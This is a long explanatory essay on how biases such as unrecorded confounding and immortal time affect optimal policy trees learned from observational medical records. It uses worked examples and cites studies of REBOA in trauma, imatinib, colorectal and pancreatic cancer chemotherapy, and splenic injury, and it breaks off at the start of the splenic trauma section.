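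Among the 803 patients who received the balloon, a predicted fall in mortality of 18 points means about 145 fewer deaths. Among the 99,812 who did not, a predicted fall of 0.8 points means about 800 fewer, and those lives could be saved only by giving some of these patients the balloon. No leaf has a predicted fall of more than 8 points, so an average fall of 0.8 points means that the tree recommends the balloon to at least roughly a tenth of them, over ten times as many patients as received it.

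The predicted benefit therefore depends on the findings that the balloon harmed many of the patients who received it and would help many dying patients who did not. Unrecorded differences between the two groups could produce both findings.

### Sicker patients got the balloon

The patients who received the balloon had much worse injuries than the others. Their median Injury Severity Score, which runs from 0 to 75, was 34, compared with 21. They received a median of 12 units of red blood cells in the first four hours, compared with 5. Surgeons opened the abdomen of 46.5 percent of them, compared with 12.1 percent of the others. Most of the differences in the paper's tables are statistically significant and many are large, although captions in the paper describe the two groups as very similar.

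Blood pressure on arrival does not reveal how sick these patients were. The median was slightly higher in patients who received the balloon (86) than in the others (82). At least a quarter of the balloon patients arrived with a pressure of 118 or more and qualified for the study only because they later needed four units of blood. Many of them probably looked stable at first and then collapsed, prompting doctors to use the balloon. A model that relies on blood pressure at arrival would rate them as healthier than they were.

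Linderman, Lin and colleagues (2021), who studied the same database, call this hidden condition occult shock in *Increased mortality with resuscitative endovascular balloon occlusion of the aorta*. They also list ongoing bleeding, the degree of shock and the extent of tissue damage as factors missing from the database that affect both the decision to use the balloon and the outcome. Bokenkamp and colleagues add the result of the FAST exam, a bedside ultrasound scan for internal bleeding, which they call a critical missing piece. Other registries record it. In Japan's national trauma registry, 45.9 percent of 2,557 patients treated with the balloon had a positive scan, according to *Use of resuscitative endovascular balloon occlusion of the aorta (REBOA) for trauma*.

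Unrecorded reasons for a treatment choice matter only if they also affect the outcome. *Learning Personalized Treatment Decisions in Precision Medicine* (Vollenweider, Schürch and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which choices unrelated to patients' outcomes had little effect on the accuracy of predictions. Unrecorded ongoing bleeding and occult shock bias the comparison between treatments because they make death more likely.

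This bias makes the balloon look harmful, and several studies found a smaller gap in mortality after adjusting for recorded severity. Linderman and colleagues compared 187 balloon patients with about 1.4 million other trauma patients and found a mortality gap of 52 percentage points, which fell to 21 points when they reweighted the other patients to match the balloon patients' vital signs and injuries. In *Nationwide Analysis of Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of the Aorta* (2019), Joseph, Zeeshan and colleagues matched 140 balloon patients to 280 similar patients, and 35.7 percent of the balloon patients died, compared with 18.9 percent of the others. In *Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of The Aorta (REBOA) And Mortality*, the gap among patients with severe pelvic fractures fell from 17 points to 6 after matching, although only 35 patients had received the balloon.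 The remaining gaps could reflect real harm, unrecorded severity or both.

Bokenkamp and colleagues adjusted for fewer injuries than Linderman and colleagues did. They left out the Injury Severity Score because a surgeon deciding whether to use a balloon would not yet know it. That is a good reason to keep it out of the tree, but the scoring models could still have used it, because they aren't used at the bedside and the patient already had the injuries on arrival.

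### When both models lack the same variable

Doubly robust scores do not solve this problem. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, explain that these scores guard against errors in either the outcome model or the propensity model, but the analyst must still have measured every relevant characteristic. If the ultrasound result is missing from the records, neither model can include it.

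Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, and the balloon has no effect on any of them. Ultrasound scans found internal bleeding in 260 of them, and doctors took this into account, but nobody entered the results in the database.

| Ultrasound (not in the records) | Balloon | No balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding found | 48 of 80 died (60%) | 108 of 180 died (60%) |
| No bleeding found | 2 of 20 died (10%) | 72 of 720 died (10%) |
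| All patients | 50 of 100 died (50%) | 180 of 900 died (20%) |

The number of deaths would be 230 whether all 1,000 patients received a balloon or none did. But the analyst sees only the bottom row. From that row, even a perfect propensity model gives every patient a 0.10 chance of receiving the balloon, and a perfect outcome model predicts a 0.50 risk of death with it and 0.20 without it.

The scores under the balloon are:

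- (1 − 0.50) / 0.10 + 0.50 = 5.5 for each of the 50 patients who received it and died
- (0 − 0.50) / 0.10 + 0.50 = −4.5 for each of the 50 who received it and survived
- 0.50 for each of the 900 who did not receive it

The total is 275 − 225 + 450 = 500, or 0.50 per patient. The corrections cancel out because the outcome model's average prediction already matches the death rate among balloon patients. The same calculation without the balloon gives 0.20. The doubly robust estimate is therefore that the balloon raises mortality by 30 percentage points, the same as the uncorrected gap, although the true effect is zero.

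A balloon that saves lives can look harmful. If it cut mortality among the patients with bleeding from 60 to 50 percent, 42 of the 100 balloon patients would have died, and the scores would still show 42 percent mortality with the balloon and 20 percent without it. More patients or more flexible models would give the same wrong answer and make it look more certain. Bokenkamp and colleagues kept evaluation separate from training by fitting new scoring models to the test half of their data, but that half lacks the ultrasound results too.

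Linderman and colleagues use a formula for the size of this bias:

bias = δ × γ

Here δ is how much more common the hidden factor is among treated patients than among untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics, and γ is how much the factor raises the risk of death. In the example, 80 percent of balloon patients and 20 percent of the others had internal bleeding, which raised the risk of death by 50 percentage points, so the bias is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The formula assumes that δ and γ are the same for all kinds of patients.

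A hidden factor could explain all of the 21-percentage-point gap that Linderman and colleagues found if it were 60 points more common among balloon patients and raised the risk of death by 35 points. They calculated that it would need to be more strongly associated with both balloon use and death than low blood pressure, pelvic fracture or an Injury Severity Score of 25. They considered such a factor unlikely, but named occult shock as a particularly important candidate. The tree study adjusted for less, so hidden factors could explain more of its result.

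### Patients had to live long enough to receive it

Another bias, called immortal-time bias, makes the balloon look helpful. It comes from immortal time, which Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, define as a period included in an analysis during which patients cannot have the outcome because of how the researchers designed the study. In their example, a study compares surgery with no surgery for lung cancer. If the surgery group contains everyone who had an operation within six months of diagnosis, all of its members must have survived until their operation. Anyone who died while waiting counts as a death without surgery.

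Bokenkamp and colleagues put a patient in the balloon arm if a doctor inserted the balloon within four hours of arrival. A patient who died after ten minutes, while a doctor was preparing the balloon, therefore counts as a death without the balloon.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive close to death and the balloon again has no effect. In the first half hour, 400 die before anyone can insert a balloon. Doctors then choose 60 of the 600 survivors at random to receive one, and half of those 60 and half of the other 540 die later. Mortality is 50 percent with the balloon (30 of 60) and 71 percent without it (670 of 940). The balloon appears to cut mortality by 21 percentage points because all 400 early deaths are counted in the group without it.

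Half an hour is a realistic delay. In the British trial described below, doctors inflated the balloon a median of 32 minutes after arrival, and in the American database it often took longer. Of the 262 patients whose balloon times Linderman and colleagues list, 205 received the balloon more than an hour after arrival.

Immortal time can reverse a study's result. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which including immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, a 44 percent lower rate of events with treatment. An analysis designed to avoid this error gave 1.12, consistent with a randomized trial. They also cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than three-quarters of which had immortal time or another avoidable bias caused by misaligned starting points. Doubly robust scores cannot correct the error because both of their models use the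 treatment labels as given.

Doctors may also avoid using the balloon on patients they consider beyond saving. In a group where 96 percent die, the few who receive it may be those who still seemed to have a chance. This is also confounding by indication, but here it makes the treatment look better.

Immortal-time bias should be strongest among patients who die within minutes, the group for whom the tree recommends the balloon. Bias from unrecorded severity should be strongest among patients whose recorded measurements look reassuring, because a doctor who uses a balloon on such a patient has probably seen something worse at the bedside. The tree recommends against the balloon for these patients. The two biases could therefore produce the tree's pattern of recommendations even if the balloon had no effect. The recommendations may still be right, but the records offer little support for them.

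The study also selected some patients using information from after the treatment decision. Patients with normal blood pressure on arrival entered the study only if they received four units of blood within four hours. The study would therefore omit such a patient if a balloon stopped the bleeding after two units and the patient survived, but include one who needed ten units because the balloon failed. This would make the balloon look worse than it is, although Hansford and colleagues warn that the direction of such biases is usually hard to predict.

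Bokenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tree's inputs may date from up to four hours after admission, so a surgeon may not have them when deciding. The balloon may also have changed some of the values, in which case adjusting for them could hide part of its effect or create a false one.

### The randomized trial

*Emergency Department Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of the Aorta (REBOA)* (Jansen, Hudson and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the UK-REBOA trial, which ran in 16 major trauma centers between October 2017 and March 2022. Doctors could enroll patients aged 16 or older with confirmed or suspected life-threatening bleeding in the torso if they thought a balloon in the aorta might help. A website randomly assigned each patient to standard care with or without the balloon. The main analysis kept patients in their assigned group whether or not they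 received a balloon.

The investigators planned to enroll 120 patients, but to stop early if the probability that the balloon strategy increased the odds of death within 90 days exceeded 90 percent. That probability reached 90.1 percent in an interim analysis of 80 patients. Ten more had joined by then, so enrollment stopped at 90.

| Deaths within | Standard care plus balloon | Standard care | Probability that the balloon strategy increased the odds of death |
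|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 11 of 46 (24%) | 2 of 44 (5%) | 99.3% |
| 6 hours | 13 of 46 (28%) | 4 of 44 (9%) | 98.6% |
| 24 hours | 17 of 46 (37%) | 10 of 44 (23%) | 91.8% |
| 90 days | 25 of 46 (54%) | 18 of 43 (42%) | 86.9% |

The 90-day odds ratio was 1.58, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.72 to 3.52, so the trial does not rule out a benefit. Jansen and colleagues had defined a worthwhile benefit in advance as an odds ratio of 0.77 or lower, and they put its probability at 3.7 percent. They think the balloon delayed treatment of the bleeding itself. Among patients who had a procedure to stop the bleeding, the procedure began a median of 83 minutes after randomization in the balloon group and 64 minutes in the standard-care group. Eight patients in the balloon group died of bleeding, compared with three on standard care.

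Doctors inflated a balloon in only 19 of the 46 patients randomly assigned to receive one. Another 17 improved before they needed it, doctors could not get into the artery of eight others, and two deteriorated before anyone could try. A database would list only the 19 as balloon patients. The 17 who improved would lower mortality in the no-balloon group, and any early deaths among the other ten would raise it. The trial kept all 46 in their assigned group, so neither kind of selection could bias the comparison.

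The trial was also small, and by chance the balloon group had a lower median blood pressure on arrival (84 compared with 99). Adjusting for this and other differences gave an odds ratio of 1.80 with an even wider interval. Most of the centers had not used the balloon before, and British hospitals operate on fewer patients with severe bleeding than hospitals in some other countries. *The end of balloons*, written by REBOA researchers, argues that these limitations may have influenced the result and that doctors should not abandon the device, though it acknowledges a risk of bias.

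Observational studies have not settled the question either. *Impact of Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of the Aorta*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found an odds ratio of 0.57 for death among trauma patients, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.61. The paper describes this as consistent with the trial because neither found a significant reduction in deaths. But the trial estimated harm while the meta-analysis estimated a benefit, and the interval is wide enough to include both a large benefit and the trial's estimate.

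### Comparing the tree with the trial

Most of the trial's patients had a measurable blood pressure on arrival, and only 8 of the 83 with data needed cardiopulmonary resuscitation at that point. The tree would have recommended against the balloon for most of the trial's patients, which matches the trial's result. This only weakly supports the tree, since a rule of never using the balloon would match equally well. The size of the effect doesn't confirm the tree either, because the trial's 14-point gap at 24 hours compares everyone assigned to each strategy, while the tree's 18 points concern patients who received the balloon.

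The trial provides much less evidence about the patients for whom the tree recommends the balloon. It enrolled few patients like them, did not report their results separately, and excluded anyone with clearly unsurvivable injuries. The estimate of roughly 800 lives saved, which makes up most of the tree's predicted benefit, is therefore based only on the records.

Some evidence suggests that the balloon could help these patients. Bokenkamp and colleagues cite a study from six American trauma centers in which more than half of the patients in cardiac arrest regained circulation after balloon inflation. But patients who regain circulation may still die, and the trial gives reasons for caution. Its largest relative difference in deaths came in the first three hours, and Jansen and colleagues note that it is difficult to get into an artery in patients in severe shock. That would be a particular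 problem in patients with no measurable blood pressure.

Bokenkamp and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, write that their tree model is "not ready for bedside use", and want to refine it with more detailed data. They also suspect that some of the tree's odder splits, such as one on body mass index, may come from flaws in the database or from the way they filled in missing values. In the abstract, however, they conclude more boldly that interpretable AI models "can improve mortality" in these patients. The study did not test this, because no patient in it received treatment based on the tree. More detailed data would make the prediction more credible if they included when surgeons chose the balloon and what they saw at the time.

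## Can matching, reweighting or trial emulation remove that bias?

Doctors often prescribe imatinib, a targeted cancer drug, after surgery for a gastrointestinal stromal tumor, an uncommon cancer of the digestive tract. Randomized trials have shown that the drug reduces recurrence on average, but not which patients could do without it. Bertsimas, Koulouras and Margonis (2024), in *The R.O.A.D. to precision medicine*, tried to identify those patients from the records of 536 people who had surgery at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Seven-year recurrence-free survival, the share of patients alive without a recurrence, was 57 percent among the 117 who took imatinib and 86 percent among the 419 who did not. The trials rule out harm on that scale, so the gap must come largely from confounding by indication, since doctors mostly prescribed the drug for the more dangerous tumors.

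The R.O.A.D. framework tries to remove this bias, including the part that comes from unrecorded factors, before it fits an Optimal Policy Tree.

### Matching on prognosis

Bertsimas and colleagues first estimated each patient's baseline risk, meaning the risk of recurrence without imatinib. They trained a random forest on the untreated patients, using tumor size, tumor site and mitotic count (the number of dividing cells seen under a microscope). They then applied the model to the treated patients as well and sorted everyone into six risk groups. Within each group, an optimization algorithm paired patients on imatinib with untreated patients whose tumors had a similar size and mitotic count. They excluded unmatched patients.

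Matching left 82 patients in each arm. Recurrence-free survival after matching was 72 percent with imatinib and 82 percent without it. Most of the change came from a 15-point rise in the treated arm, so matching probably removed high-risk patients on imatinib who had no similar untreated patient in the records. The matched cohort therefore offers less evidence about patients with the most dangerous tumors.

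The imatinib arm still did worse, which Bertsimas and colleagues attribute to unrecorded factors that matching can't balance. The baseline model was also trained on patients whom doctors had chosen not to treat, so it probably underestimates the risk of treated patients. The remaining gap could also be due to chance, since a difference of this size is not statistically significant in 164 patients (p = 0.3).

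### Weighting patients by their outcomes

The second step fits a separate outcome model to each matched arm. When training the model for imatinib, Bertsimas and colleagues gave extra weight to patients who took the drug and had no recurrence. A weight of 2 counts each of these patients twice. The model then predicts better results on imatinib for everyone.

| Matched patients | Seven-year recurrence-free survival with imatinib | Without imatinib |
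|---|---|---|
| Observed | 72% | 82% |
| Predicted, no extra weight | 77% | 82% |
| Predicted, weight 1.5 | 79% | 82% |
| Predicted, weight 2 | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted, weight 2.25 (chosen) | 85% | 82% |

The last step fits an Optimal Policy Tree to the two models' predictions, without the doubly robust correction. The tree recommends imatinib for patients with a mitotic count of 10.5 or more, for tumors of at least 5.05 cm outside the stomach, and for stomach tumors larger than 7.15 cm unless the mitotic count is below 1.5.

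The argument for the weights relies on trials showing that imatinib doesn't cause recurrences. A model that predicts more recurrences with the drug must therefore be biased, by at least the size of the predicted harm. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that it is enough to cancel the effect of the hidden factors without identifying them. They reweight past the point where the two arms are equal because even a slightly effective drug should do better than no drug. They add that the same approach could correct the opposite bias, where healthier patients received the drug.

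Ordinary reweighting uses propensity scores, which depend on patients' characteristics and treatments. Weights that depend on the outcome change the result directly. Suppose 100 patients received drug A and 20 died, while 100 received drug B and 30 died. An analyst who suspects that hidden factors favored A gives extra weight to the deaths on A and the survivors on B, which raises A's estimated death rate and lowers B's.

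| Weight | Mortality on A | Mortality on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 1.2 | 23.1% | 26.3% |
| 1.31 | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| 1.5 | 27.3% | 22.2% |
| 1.8 | 31.0% | 19.2% |

At a weight of 1.8, the 20 deaths on A count as 36 out of 116, and the 70 survivors on B count as 126 out of 156. Drug B's death rate now looks about 12 percentage points lower than A's, although no patient's outcome has changed. The weight multiplies the odds of death on A and divides the odds of death on B. Before weighting, the odds on B were 1.71 times those on A, so any weight above the square root of 1.71, or about 1.31, reverses the ranking. A large enough weight can reverse almost any comparison, and the 200 records can't be used to tell which weight is right. A study of heart-valve disease has reused this kind of reweighting.

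### How the researchers chose the weight

The argument from the trials only sets a minimum weight of about 2. To choose among larger values, Bertsimas and colleagues used 557 Polish patients who had surgery before imatinib was available, 190 of whom had a recurrence. They fitted trees with different weights and calculated each tree's sensitivity (the share of patients with a recurrence for whom it recommended imatinib) and specificity (the share of patients without a recurrence for whom it recommended no drug). A weight of 1.5 gave 85 percent sensitivity and 76 percent specificity, 2.25 gave 89 and 70 percent, and 3.25 gave 94 and 52 percent. They chose 2.25 because larger weights lowered specificity a lot and raised sensitivity only a little.

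They then reported 89 and 70 percent as the tree's results in an external cohort, and compared them with the entry criteria of two imatinib trials. One set had a sensitivity of 82 percent, and the other had a sensitivity of 91 percent and a specificity of 63 percent. But they had already used the Polish patients' data in choosing the weight, so this wasn't an independent test.

A separate cohort of untreated patients would still not have tested the tree's estimates of benefit. No Polish patient took imatinib, so the cohort shows who had a recurrence without the drug, not whom the drug would have helped. If the tree recommends imatinib to a patient whose tumor would return despite it, the check counts that as a success. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the drug would have prevented the recurrences. The tree may still be a good guide to risk, which is useful for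 a drug known to work.

Bertsimas and colleagues chose 2.25 partly because they considered missing a patient who needs treatment worse than overtreating one, and they write that other users could weigh the two differently. Their preference is a reasonable clinical judgment, but it doesn't affect the amount of hidden confounding in the New York records.

Their analysis of 293 patients with known tumor mutations shows how unstable the weight can be. After matching, patients on imatinib already had higher recurrence-free survival than the others (82 versus 76 percent). Bertsimas and colleagues took the difference's lack of statistical significance as a sign of hidden confounding, but a real benefit of six points would usually not reach significance in a cohort of 130. In this analysis, a weight of 1.15 was enough to make the predictions favor imatinib, compared with 2 in the main analysis. They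 chose 1.5, for which the paper gives a specificity of 44 percent in a table and 67 percent in the text.

They also applied the framework to 164 patients from a randomized trial of radiotherapy for sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue. Because treatment was randomized, they used no outcome weights. Among 936 other patients who had not received radiotherapy, the tree recommended it for 90 percent of those whose cancer returned (its sensitivity) and 86 percent of those whose cancer did not (a specificity of 14 percent), so it barely separated the two groups.

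### Taking the weight from a randomized trial

A randomized trial in similar patients would justify a particular weight, because it shows what the average outcome in each arm should be. In *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation*, Bertsimas, Koulouras and colleagues (2025) used the JCOG0603 trial for this purpose. The trial compared surgery alone with surgery followed by chemotherapy in 300 randomly assigned patients whose colorectal cancer had spread only to the liver. The researchers had the trial's published averages but not its patient data.

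They started with 779 patients who met the trial's entry criteria, drawn from an international group of hospitals. Of these, 140 had received chemotherapy after surgery. Their algorithm selected 108 patients from each arm so that the predicted baseline risk and the mix of patients resembled the trial's. For example, 79 percent had tumors on the left side, as in the trial.

In the records, five-year recurrence-free survival was 38 percent with chemotherapy and 34 percent without it, although one sentence in the paper swaps the two figures. The trial had found 49 and 39 percent. The researchers brought the predictions into line with the trial by giving a weight of 1.5 to chemotherapy patients without a recurrence and 1.25 to surgery-only patients without one. The odds calculation above gives similar weights, about 1.6 and 1.2. The weights therefore add only the trial's two average results to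 the records.

Building a policy tree requires estimates of how the treatment effect differs between patients, which can't be worked out from the average effect alone. In the invented example below, half of the patients have large tumors. The drug prevents recurrences only in patients with small tumors, but doctors gave it to those patients only when something unrecorded worried them. The analyst knows from a trial that 25 percent of patients on the drug should have a recurrence, and matches that figure by giving treated patients without a recurrence a weight of 1.46.

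| Recurrence | Without the drug | With the drug, true | With the drug, in the records | With the drug, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tumors | 40% | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| Small tumors | 20% | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| All patients | 30% | 25% | 32.5% | 25% |

The average is now correct, but the drug appears to help patients with large tumors by 9 points and those with small tumors by 1 point. The true benefits are 0 points for large tumors and 10 for small ones. A single weight would be right for both groups only if the hidden bias changed the odds of recurrence equally in each. To justify weights for a tree, researchers would need trial results within its subgroups, or a sample of patients in whom they had measured the missing factor.

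The study included a check within subgroups. Bertsimas and colleagues sent two finished trees to the team that had run the JCOG0603 trial and did not change the trees after that team applied them to the trial's patients. This is a much stronger test than the one in the imatinib study.

| | Matched records | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| First tree, chemotherapy recommended: gain in median recurrence-free survival | 22.2 months (p = 0.001) | 24.0 months (p = 0.05) |
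| Second tree, chemotherapy recommended: gain | 21.7 months (p < 0.001) | 20.4 months (p = 0.01) |
| First tree, chemotherapy not recommended | No significant benefit (p = 0.24) | No significant benefit (p = 0.43) |
| Second tree, chemotherapy not recommended | No significant benefit (p = 0.11) | No significant benefit (p = 0.94) |

Bertsimas and colleagues call the validation fully successful. But both trees recommended chemotherapy to about 85 percent of patients, and the trial had found an average benefit, so almost any rule that treated most patients would have passed the first part of the test. The second part concerns the remaining 15 percent, about 45 of the trial's patients. In a group that small, chemotherapy could have a substantial benefit that isn't statistically significant. Testing whether the effect differed between the two groups would be more informative than separate p-values.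 The comparison also used patients' actual outcomes, so it tested the trees' subgroups but not the weights directly.

The researchers also compared two established prognostic scores between the arms in each leaf, found no significant differences, and concluded that neither recorded nor unrecorded confounding remained. The scores contain only recorded factors, so the comparison can't rule out unrecorded confounding. The same study had already balanced the recorded factors and still found chemotherapy results 11 points below the trial's.

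### Starting the clock when the decision is made

The colorectal study extends a method called target trial emulation. In this method, researchers describe the randomized trial they would like to run, including who could enter, which treatments they would compare and when follow-up would start. Then they analyze the records as closely to that plan as they can. Gutman and colleagues recommend similar planning for treatment recommendations, with a single decision at a defined time and only information available before that time as input. Fixing the time also helps researchers work out what the doctor knew, and so which factors could have influenced the choice.

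In the balloon study, such a plan would start follow-up when a surgeon first had to choose a treatment, count early deaths in the arm the surgeon had chosen, and ignore blood that patients received later.

Landmark analysis is a simpler remedy for immortal-time bias. The analyst chooses a time after the start of follow-up, excludes everyone who has had the outcome by then, groups the rest by the treatment they have received so far, and compares their outcomes from then on. In the earlier example of a balloon with no effect, 400 of 1,000 patients died in the first half hour. A landmark at half an hour excludes them, and later mortality is 50 percent with or without the balloon.

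| Source of bias | Target trial emulation | Landmark analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths counted as untreated | Removes it by assigning patients to a strategy from the start | Removes it for deaths before the landmark, but gives no answer about them |
| Choosing patients by later events | Removes it if entry depends only on earlier information | Adds some, because patients must survive to the landmark |
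| Recorded differences between arms | Needs matching or weighting as well | Needs matching or weighting as well |
| Unrecorded differences between arms | Leaves it | Leaves it, and can increase it if treatment affects who survives to the landmark |

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán wrote, in a passage that Bertsimas and colleagues quote, that emulation "cannot overcome confounding bias from non-comparable treatment groups". He adds that this bias may be especially serious when a study compares a treatment with no treatment, as the balloon, imatinib and colorectal studies all do.

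Procaccio, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *Second-line chemotherapy after gemcitabine plus nab-paclitaxel in metastatic pancreatic cancer*, compared several active treatments. Their design has some features of target trial emulation, though they don't use the term. All 704 patients, from 41 Italian centers, had received the same first-line treatment. Follow-up began when each patient started second-line chemotherapy, so no one could end up in the wrong arm by dying before treatment.

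The researchers used propensity scores to weight the patients in five treatment groups. Important differences remained for two treatments, a single-drug treatment that doctors gave to frailer patients and FOLFIRINOX, an intensive combination that they gave to fitter ones. The policy tree covers only the other three treatments (FOLFIRI, FOLFOX, and liposomal irinotecan with fluorouracil), which 571 patients received.

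For the first 3.5 months, the cancer progressed at about the same rate in all three treatment groups. After that, patients on liposomal irinotecan did better. Procaccio and colleagues describe this pattern as immortal-time bias and address it with a landmark analysis at 3.5 months. But patients in all three groups could have the outcome from the first day, so no group had immortal time. A delayed benefit, or a benefit in only some patients, would produce the same curves.

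The landmark model is still a sensible way to handle a delayed difference. It first estimates each patient's chance of reaching 3.5 months without progression, then the chance of reaching 12 months for those who get that far. If these were 50 and 16 percent, the overall chance of reaching 12 months would be 8 percent. Unlike a plain landmark analysis, this keeps the early failures in the result. But the second estimate compares only patients who did well at first, and those patients may differ from one drug to another.

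The tree recommends liposomal irinotecan for patients with tumors in the head or body of the pancreas who have no physical limitations, and for patients with some limitations if a blood marker called CA19-9 is low. It recommends one of the cheaper combinations for the rest. Procaccio and colleagues fitted the tree to 70 percent of the patients and tested it on the other 30 percent, but both groups came from the same records and shared any hidden bias. The paper lists organ function, other illnesses and insurance limits among the unmeasured influences. Of the patients on liposomal irinotecan, 45 percent had no physical limitations, compared with 22 percent on FOLFIRI and 18 percent on FOLFOX. The models could adjust for this recorded difference, but it suggests that doctors also judged fitness differently in ways that weren't recorded.

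The study also includes patients from 2013 onward, but liposomal irinotecan only became available in Italy in June 2016, through a special access program. Earlier patients could not have received it, so any improvement in care over time could make the drug look more effective than it is. A trial comparing the three treatments would have enrolled nobody before that date. Procaccio and colleagues call the tree a proof of concept and want external or prospective validation before anyone uses it.

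### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Instead of trying to remove hidden confounding, researchers can calculate how much of it would be needed to explain a result. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2016, expresses this as one number. For a risk ratio RR above 1, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

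If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. An odds ratio can replace the risk ratio when the outcome is rare. When at least 15 percent of patients have the outcome, the square root of the odds ratio is a better approximation.

In the matched study by Joseph and colleagues, the risk ratio for death with the balloon was 1.89. The E-value is 1.89 + √(1.89 × 0.89), or about 3.2, which means a hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it were 3.2 times as common among balloon patients and also multiplied the risk of death by 3.2, beyond the differences that matching had already removed. Imbalances that large do occur between these groups. In the records behind the balloon tree, abdominal surgery was 3.8 times as common among patients who received the balloon.

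A factor whose link with treatment is weaker than the E-value can still account for the observed risk ratio if its link with the outcome is strong enough. A factor that is *a* times as common among treated patients and multiplies the risk by *b* can produce a risk ratio of at most *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). The E-value is the value of *a* and *b*, when the two are equal, that makes this maximum match the observed ratio. In the earlier ultrasound example, the balloon had no effect, but the observed ratio was 2.5, with an E-value of 4.4. Internal bleeding was 4 times as common among balloon patients and multiplied the risk of death by 6, so it could produce a ratio of up to 24/9, or 2.67.

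An E-value has to be compared with plausible hidden factors, so no fixed value makes a result safe. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers can misuse the number and call for reporting guidelines. They cite a survey of 69 papers without E-values, 52 of which didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. Each E-value also covers only one comparison, while a policy tree makes a comparison in every leaf and chooses the leaves by their results.

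### Learning a policy that allows for hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, account for hidden confounding while searching for the policy. They assume that unrecorded factors could have multiplied or divided a patient's odds of receiving a treatment by at most Γ, so Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, a patient whose records suggest a 0.25 chance of receiving drug A (odds of 1 to 3) could really have had odds as low as 1 to 6 or as high as 2 to 3, which is a chance between 0.14 and 0.40. If that patient received A, they represent between 2.5 and 7 patients, rather than exactly four as in the doubly robust example.

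For each candidate policy, the algorithm finds the weights within these limits that make the policy look worst compared with a baseline such as current care. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case. If no policy beats the baseline in its worst case, the algorithm can return the baseline. Kallus and Zhou proved that the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of patients grows. The proof assumes that the true hidden confounding stays within Γ and that overlap holds.

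In the earlier example with 20 and 30 deaths, if every patient had an even chance of receiving either drug, the worst case for A gives its deaths Γ times the weight of its survivors, and gives B's survivors Γ times the weight of its deaths. This is the same calculation as the earlier outcome reweighting, and the drugs tie at Γ = 1.31. But Kallus and Zhou treat the weighted result as one end of a range that also includes the original 20 and 30 percent, while the R.O.A.D. framework uses a single weighted result as its estimate.

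Later methods narrow the range. In this example, the 100 patients on each drug should represent all 200, but at Γ = 1.31 the worst-case weights make those on A represent 187 and those on B 215. If both totals must be 200, the drugs tie only at Γ = 1.5, where the 20 deaths on A count 2.5 times and the 30 on B count 1.67 times, which makes 50 deaths in 200 for each. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives the narrowest limits that a given Γ allows, including for more than two treatments. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns such limits into doubly robust scores that the policytree package can use to search for a tree.

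Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy after menopause in both an observational study and a randomized trial. The observational study had suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 percent, but researchers stopped the trial early because the treated women had more coronary heart disease. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, which represented symptom relief.

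With a moderate bonus, policies that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better for some values of Γ. With a small bonus, the robust method avoided harm by treating nobody, but with a large one it treated too few women and did worse than the ordinary methods. The hidden confounding in this test was real, though the policies were formulas rather than trees and the bonus was invented.

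The result still depends on Γ, which can't be estimated from the records. A common way to choose it is to leave out one recorded characteristic at a time and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone study, the odds changed by no more than about 20 percent for most characteristics other than age, so Kallus and Zhou suggest guarding against a Γ of up to 1.2. This assumes that the missing factor influenced doctors no more than the recorded ones did, which would be a poor assumption for the ultrasound result in trauma.

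At a realistic Γ, a policy can end up recommending treatment for almost nobody. Jin and colleagues studied a job-training program with randomly assigned eligibility, which gave them an outside benchmark for the people who chose to take part. The benchmark suggested a Γ of 2.5 for a policy designed to improve on training nobody. That policy recommended training for almost nobody at a Γ of 1.5 or higher, but for nearly everyone when hidden confounding was ignored.

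Gutman and colleagues would give no recommendation to patients for whom the range of plausible effects includes both benefit and harm. Researchers could apply this rule to each leaf of a policy tree and report the value of Γ at which the leaf's recommendation is no longer supported.

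## What can a tree conclude from a few patients who received a treatment?

A blow to the abdomen can tear the spleen badly enough to cause fatal bleeding. Doctors can remove the spleen (splenectomy), block the bleeding artery through a catheter (embolization), or observe the patient. Guidelines advise immediate surgery when the patient's circulation is unstable. Most doctors follow them, so the records contain few unstable patients who had an embolization.

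### A tree for injuries to the spleen

Panossian, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Using Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Management of Blunt Splenic Trauma*, applied Optimal Policy Trees to 54,345 adults from the same American trauma database as the balloon study. Doctors observed 83.8 percent of them, removed the spleen in 13.1 percent and embolized it in 3.1 percent. The researchers fitted one tree for the 1,366 patients who arrived with a systolic blood pressure below 70 and another for the 52,217 with a pressure of 70 or more. Both trees use the shock index, the heart rate divided by the systolic pressure, which usually rises as a patient loses blood.

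| Patients | Recommendation |
|---|---|
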